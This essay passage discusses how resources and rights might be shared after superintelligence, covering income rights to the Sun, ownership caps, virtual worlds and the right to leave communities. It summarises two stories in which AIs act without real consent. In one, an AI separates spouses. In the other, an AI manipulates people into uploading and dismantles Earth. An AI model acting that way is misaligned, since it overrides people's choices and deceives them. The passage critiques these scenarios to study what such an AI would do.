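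Early winners could also use their resources to win the later rounds, so the rules would have to handicap them. And they would have centuries to persuade everyone that the unallocated resources should be theirs. The wilderness proposal is relevant because a promise to share later is least secure just before it is due.

Universal rights would protect people without making them equal. A ban on torture applies as much to someone with no property as to the owner of a thousand galaxies. But somebody has to decide what the words mean, and according to the supplement, a superintelligence might have to think hard about where exactly torture begins. One reader asked why, if AI systems could settle that, people wouldn't have them work on the rest of moral philosophy before negotiating over space. A member of the AI Futures Project largely agreed, saying that the epilogue makes one possible solution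 concrete and that in practice people should mostly let AI systems work on these problems. The member also conceded that making AI systems good enough at philosophy may be very difficult.

Other proposals would limit inequality without managing every share. *Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026) discusses a legal right to the income from a fraction of the Sun, similar to the payments that people in Alaska receive from oil. If eight billion people split the Sun equally, each would have about 2,400 times as much power as the whole world uses today. The author worries that legal obstacles could slow the solar industry while it is still young. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* considers a cap on how much anyone may own, anywhere from one star system to a million. The cap is meant for safety, because an enforcer with far more resources than anyone else could stop an owner who became dangerous.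 It would also reduce inequality, though the greatest remaining inequality would be between the enforcer and everyone else.

A guaranteed minimum that nobody can sell would best protect someone who doesn't know her place in such a future, because it rules out the worst result and doesn't depend on early winners keeping a promise.

### Owning the world that others live in

A claim on a galaxy could also give its owner power over the people who live there. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that some people would keep their claims so they could create new beings who worship them. Others might found strict religious societies. Another commenter defends letting them do so, arguing that the likely alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values should rule the universe, and that agreements to tolerate one another have ended many religious wars.

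That commenter would be surprised if such a society kept the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. But believers could ask their AI assistants to keep them faithful. Someone among billions of believers would probably try this, and others might copy it to show that they were just as devoted, so the practice could spread without anyone planning a permanent society.

Digital people would be easier to confine, because whoever runs their computer also controls their surroundings. Besides the ruler's reset button, Karnofsky considers virtual worlds whose designers program some feature never to change, such as who holds office or which religion people practise. A forbidden act that would only be risky in a physical country might be impossible in a virtual world. The same control could protect people, for example by making it impossible to injure anyone, so fixed surroundings aren't objectionable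 in themselves. But somebody chose the rules of the virtual world and could have chosen others, so the inhabitants can reasonably ask for a justification, which nobody needs to give for gravity.

In Yudkowsky's story *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009), a powerful AI gives people much of what they want on terms they didn't set. A married man wakes to find that it has moved the men to Mars and the women to Venus, and has given each of them a new companion designed to make them happier than their husband or wife could. The AI's maker had tried to build in safeguards but got them slightly wrong. The man may well come to love his companion, but he still has a complaint, because the AI separated him from his wife without asking either of them.

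In the story *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, an AI built for a children's game has the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". It is allowed to upload only people who agree, and everyone it uploads becomes a pony in a virtual world tailored to them. Most characters end up delighted. The ponies are an accident of which game the AI was built for, and the uploaded people would have had another kind of paradise if it had been built for a different one.

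The consent in this story is much weaker than it looks, because the AI is far better at persuasion than any human. As more people leave, ordinary society falls apart, so those who remain have less reason to stay. Eventually the AI takes the Earth apart to build more computers. The offer can be fair to the first person who accepts it but close to an ultimatum for the last, and by then nobody can return.

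### Is a right to leave enough?

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick proposed a framework in which people could form any kind of community, however strict, as long as its members were free to leave. People who could easily leave but choose to stay have at least some reason of their own for living there. One commenter suggests adding a right to leave to the rules in *AI 2040*. This right would help most of the people in both stories if they still had somewhere to go.

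The right to leave a community can be worth little in practice. The Hutterites, a Christian group in North America, own their farms in common. When one colony expelled several members who had joined another church, the former members claimed a share of its property. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were entitled to none of it. They were free to live elsewhere, but they had to start again without the wealth they had helped to create. Giving people a share of resources that they could take with them but not sell would solve this problem, which is another argument for that remedy.

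People also need to know what alternatives they could leave for. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the children might want a different life and that the court should have asked them. A child in a virtual world might never learn that anything exists outside it. For her to be able to use her right to leave, somebody would have to tell her about other worlds and check that her parents or rulers hadn't hidden the exit. That requires much closer supervision than Forethought's nightwatchmen are supposed to provide.

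A right to revise one's choice could help people who freely entered a virtual world and later changed their minds. For example, the designers might have to pause the world every 50 years and ask each inhabitant, in private, whether she wants to stay. If someone who would be better off elsewhere had a 10% chance of realising it at each review, she would have an 88% chance of leaving within 20 reviews. But 20 reviews would take a thousand years, and if someone had edited her desires so that she couldn't want to leave, she would have no chance of leaving at any review.

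Some people want to bind themselves, for example by marrying or taking religious vows, and a promise they could cancel at any moment would mean less to them. One commenter on *AI 2040* suggests banning permanent commitments unless people have some awareness of what they give up. Another proposes that an AI warn people whenever they would certainly wish later that it had. A warning would leave people free to choose, but the AI would have to predict their later wishes, and a person who has lived for a thousand years may want things that her present self finds alien.

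Even a perfect right to leave would do little to change the distribution of property. Anyone who moved to another galaxy would still be subject to the system that decided who owns the galaxies. If every place already had an owner, a person without a share could only choose whose rules to live under. The expansion of the universe would limit that choice too, because most galaxies will eventually move out of reach of each other, and anyone born after that will have to choose among places nearby.
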